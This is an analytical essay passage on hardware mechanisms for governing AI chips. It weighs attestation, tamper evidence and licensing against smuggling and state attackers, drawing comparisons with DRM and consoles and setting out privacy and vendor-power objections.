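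CNAS recommends a public prize for breaking the security features of existing AI chips. It also proposes letting chips into riskier countries in stages as their defences pass harder tests. This would be more open than the secret laboratory reports behind the old terminal approvals.

### Fewer buyers, richer attackers

AI chips are easier to regulate than phones in that there are so few of them. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. A regulator could know the main buyers by name, whereas Sony will never know most of its customers that well.

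Large clusters are also hard to hide or move quickly. Ten thousand H100s draw about seven megawatts at full load, not counting the rest of the building. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. Inspectors can visit a data centre, but no government will send them to check every PlayStation.

A person can modify a console at home alone, but tampering with thousands of chips in a data centre would involve technicians, engineers and managers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers and interviews with staff as separate layers of verification, partly because they could expose attempts to defeat the hardware. This protection would weaken if a company needed fewer people or chose them for their loyalty.

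But attackers of AI chips may include intelligence services, which none of the consumer systems was mainly built to resist. Ansari thinks even a state could not economically open and alter thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger is that it could insert a weakness during design, packaging or manufacture. Unique keys would offer little protection against this, because every chip in a production run would have the same weakness.

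Chip makers also have less incentive to secure their devices than Microsoft did, because smuggling doesn't necessarily reduce their sales the way piracy reduced Microsoft's game sales. One hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that it was "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to accept lower performance for better security.

Time is also short. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection. Ansari adds another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. By then, more factories outside American influence may be able to make competitive chips without these features.

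### The iPhone and DRM comparisons

CNAS uses consumer devices as evidence that chip governance is feasible. It points out that security features in iPhone chips stop people from installing unauthorised apps, that Google remotely checks the chips in its own data centres, and that many multiplayer games use trusted platform modules against cheating. AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the necessary features.

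These examples are good evidence that companies can build attestation into millions of devices without making them unpleasant to use, but weaker evidence that attestation would hold up against smugglers. Most iPhone owners don't want to defeat Apple's protections, and Google has no reason to deceive itself about its own chips. CNAS accepts much of this and calls for considerable hardening first.

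Rohlf agrees that the iPhone's Secure Enclave has largely held up, but thinks this is weak evidence that AI chips would too, because an adversary trying to evade export controls would invest far more than people who jailbreak phones. Rohlf considers chip governance an old solution under a new name, because its design and enforcement methods closely resemble digital rights management (DRM), the technology that restricts copying of films, music and games.

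In *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, Schneier recalls a 1999 paper he wrote with Adam Shostack about the difficulty of giving people devices that contain secrets they must not learn. DRM and AI chips in a smuggler's data centre both have this problem.

DRM for films also has a problem that AI chips don't share. Once one person has removed the protection from a film, everyone else can copy the result at almost no cost, so one break at the weakest point defeats the whole system. An H100 can't be copied, so a smuggler who defeats the check on one chip still has to obtain and alter the next. The console modchip is therefore a better comparison than the pirated film, and the number of devices an attacker must physically handle matters a great deal.

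The film comparison becomes relevant again if the aim is to prevent someone from training a dangerous model. The trained model is a file, and as Ansari notes, anyone who obtains it can copy it. A single cluster that escapes the rules for a few months could produce a model that spreads far beyond it. A regulator who wants to prevent a particular kind of model from existing can therefore tolerate very little leakage, less than one who only wants to slow the flow of chips.

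### Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing

Ansari's case for tamper evidence depends on who the attacker is. Companies would mostly attack firmware or disguise their work, and existing protections such as signed firmware can make this cost more than obeying the rules. Well-funded criminal groups might measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage, so the hardware should make those attacks expensive too. Against a state, Ansari asks only that tampering leave traces for inspectors to find. The model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks countries' nuclear materials against their declarations but can't physically stop a government from breaking its promises.

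CNAS also puts tamper evidence first, considering it sufficient where inspectors can sometimes visit. It treats tamper-proof chips as a later goal that would reduce the need for visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, using seals, cameras and possibly remote attestation. According to the paper, these chips would help identify violators but would need to be backed by enforcement.

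Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose an operator has altered 1,000 of the 10,000 chips in a cluster, and every alteration leaves a visible trace. An inspector who examines 30 chips at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the operator has altered only 100, the chance falls to about 26 per cent, and the inspector would need to examine roughly 300 chips to raise it to 95 per cent. Sampling is therefore good at detecting large-scale tampering but can easily miss the few altered chips that could connect separate groups.

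CNAS distinguishes three kinds of attackers: those who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery, and those who don't care whether they are discovered. A company that plans to move its chips to China and then dissolve is in the third group, so a broken seal will not worry it.

Ansari's standard is the right one for declared data centres in countries that admit inspectors, including many of the places through which smugglers now send chips. It is cheaper and closer to ready, and a false alarm leads to a visit instead of a destroyed chip. But it can't stop anyone from using chips that have already disappeared. To do that, a regulator would need chips that disable themselves and can withstand years of attack by their owner. The precedents give little reason to expect such chips to withstand attack by a state.

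### Owner control, privacy and vendor power

Some people oppose these controls whether or not they work. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, objects to temporary licences because they would let a chip maker or the American government decide how customers use machines they have bought. Vipra compares the controls to DRM, which has tied customers to particular companies and made it impossible to preserve some works. Jay Freeman, who ran an alternative app store for jailbroken iPhones, similarly complained to the US Copyright Office in 2012 that phone and console makers were using their control of hardware to decide who could write and distribute software.

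Supporters reply that many buyers would otherwise face a total ban. CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department could relax restrictions on chips with approved security features, which would let a customer buy a limited chip instead of none. This is a fair answer only if the government does relax the restrictions, because adding licences to the existing controls would only reduce customers' freedom.

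Licensing would also cause problems for old chips. Data-centre hardware eventually reaches small companies, universities and hobbyists, and a licence that nobody renews would make working machines unusable. Recyclers already face this problem with locked iPhones. A rule could lift the controls on chips at a certain age, once smugglers had little to gain from them.

Critics who raise privacy concerns often cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls. It had a back door for government agencies and was never widely used. CNAS contrasts Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects the customer's data, and argues that chip controls could follow Apple's example. A location check can show that a chip is outside China without revealing what it is computing.

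Plan A, a proposal for AI chip regulation, would let the United States and China know where all the AI chips are, so that neither could secretly break an agreement. Critics called it a "global panopticon". In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander urges these critics to criticise the plan's specific restrictions instead, which would mostly mean inspections, paperwork and higher costs for a few powerful companies.

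That is a good reply about ordinary people, who don't own $30,000 chips. It is less reassuring for companies that rent chips and may have trade secrets to protect, and for governments with military projects. Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification incompatible. Vipra also expects governments to extend the controls beyond their original purpose, and gives the example of police who obtain facial recognition to find missing children and then use it for mass surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues want to exempt gaming chips and other low-risk hardware, but a later government could narrow the exemption.

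The precedents, notably Google's exclusion of GrapheneOS, give the most support to the objection about vendor power. A company or government that issued licences for AI chips could do much more damage by favouring some customers over others. Vipra adds that other countries couldn't verify that the United States wasn't making unrestricted chips for itself.

One answer is to require several governments to approve any decision to disable chips. Ansari thinks this might make the idea more acceptable, but notes that nobody has worked out a detailed design. Baker and colleagues propose a more modest arrangement. The inspected country would issue licences from a small, known set of its own chips, and the inspecting country would monitor every message to and from them. The inspectors would learn how many licences there were but could not refuse one. They could no longer stop a violation, but the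 owner would no longer have to fear that a rival government could switch off its data centres.
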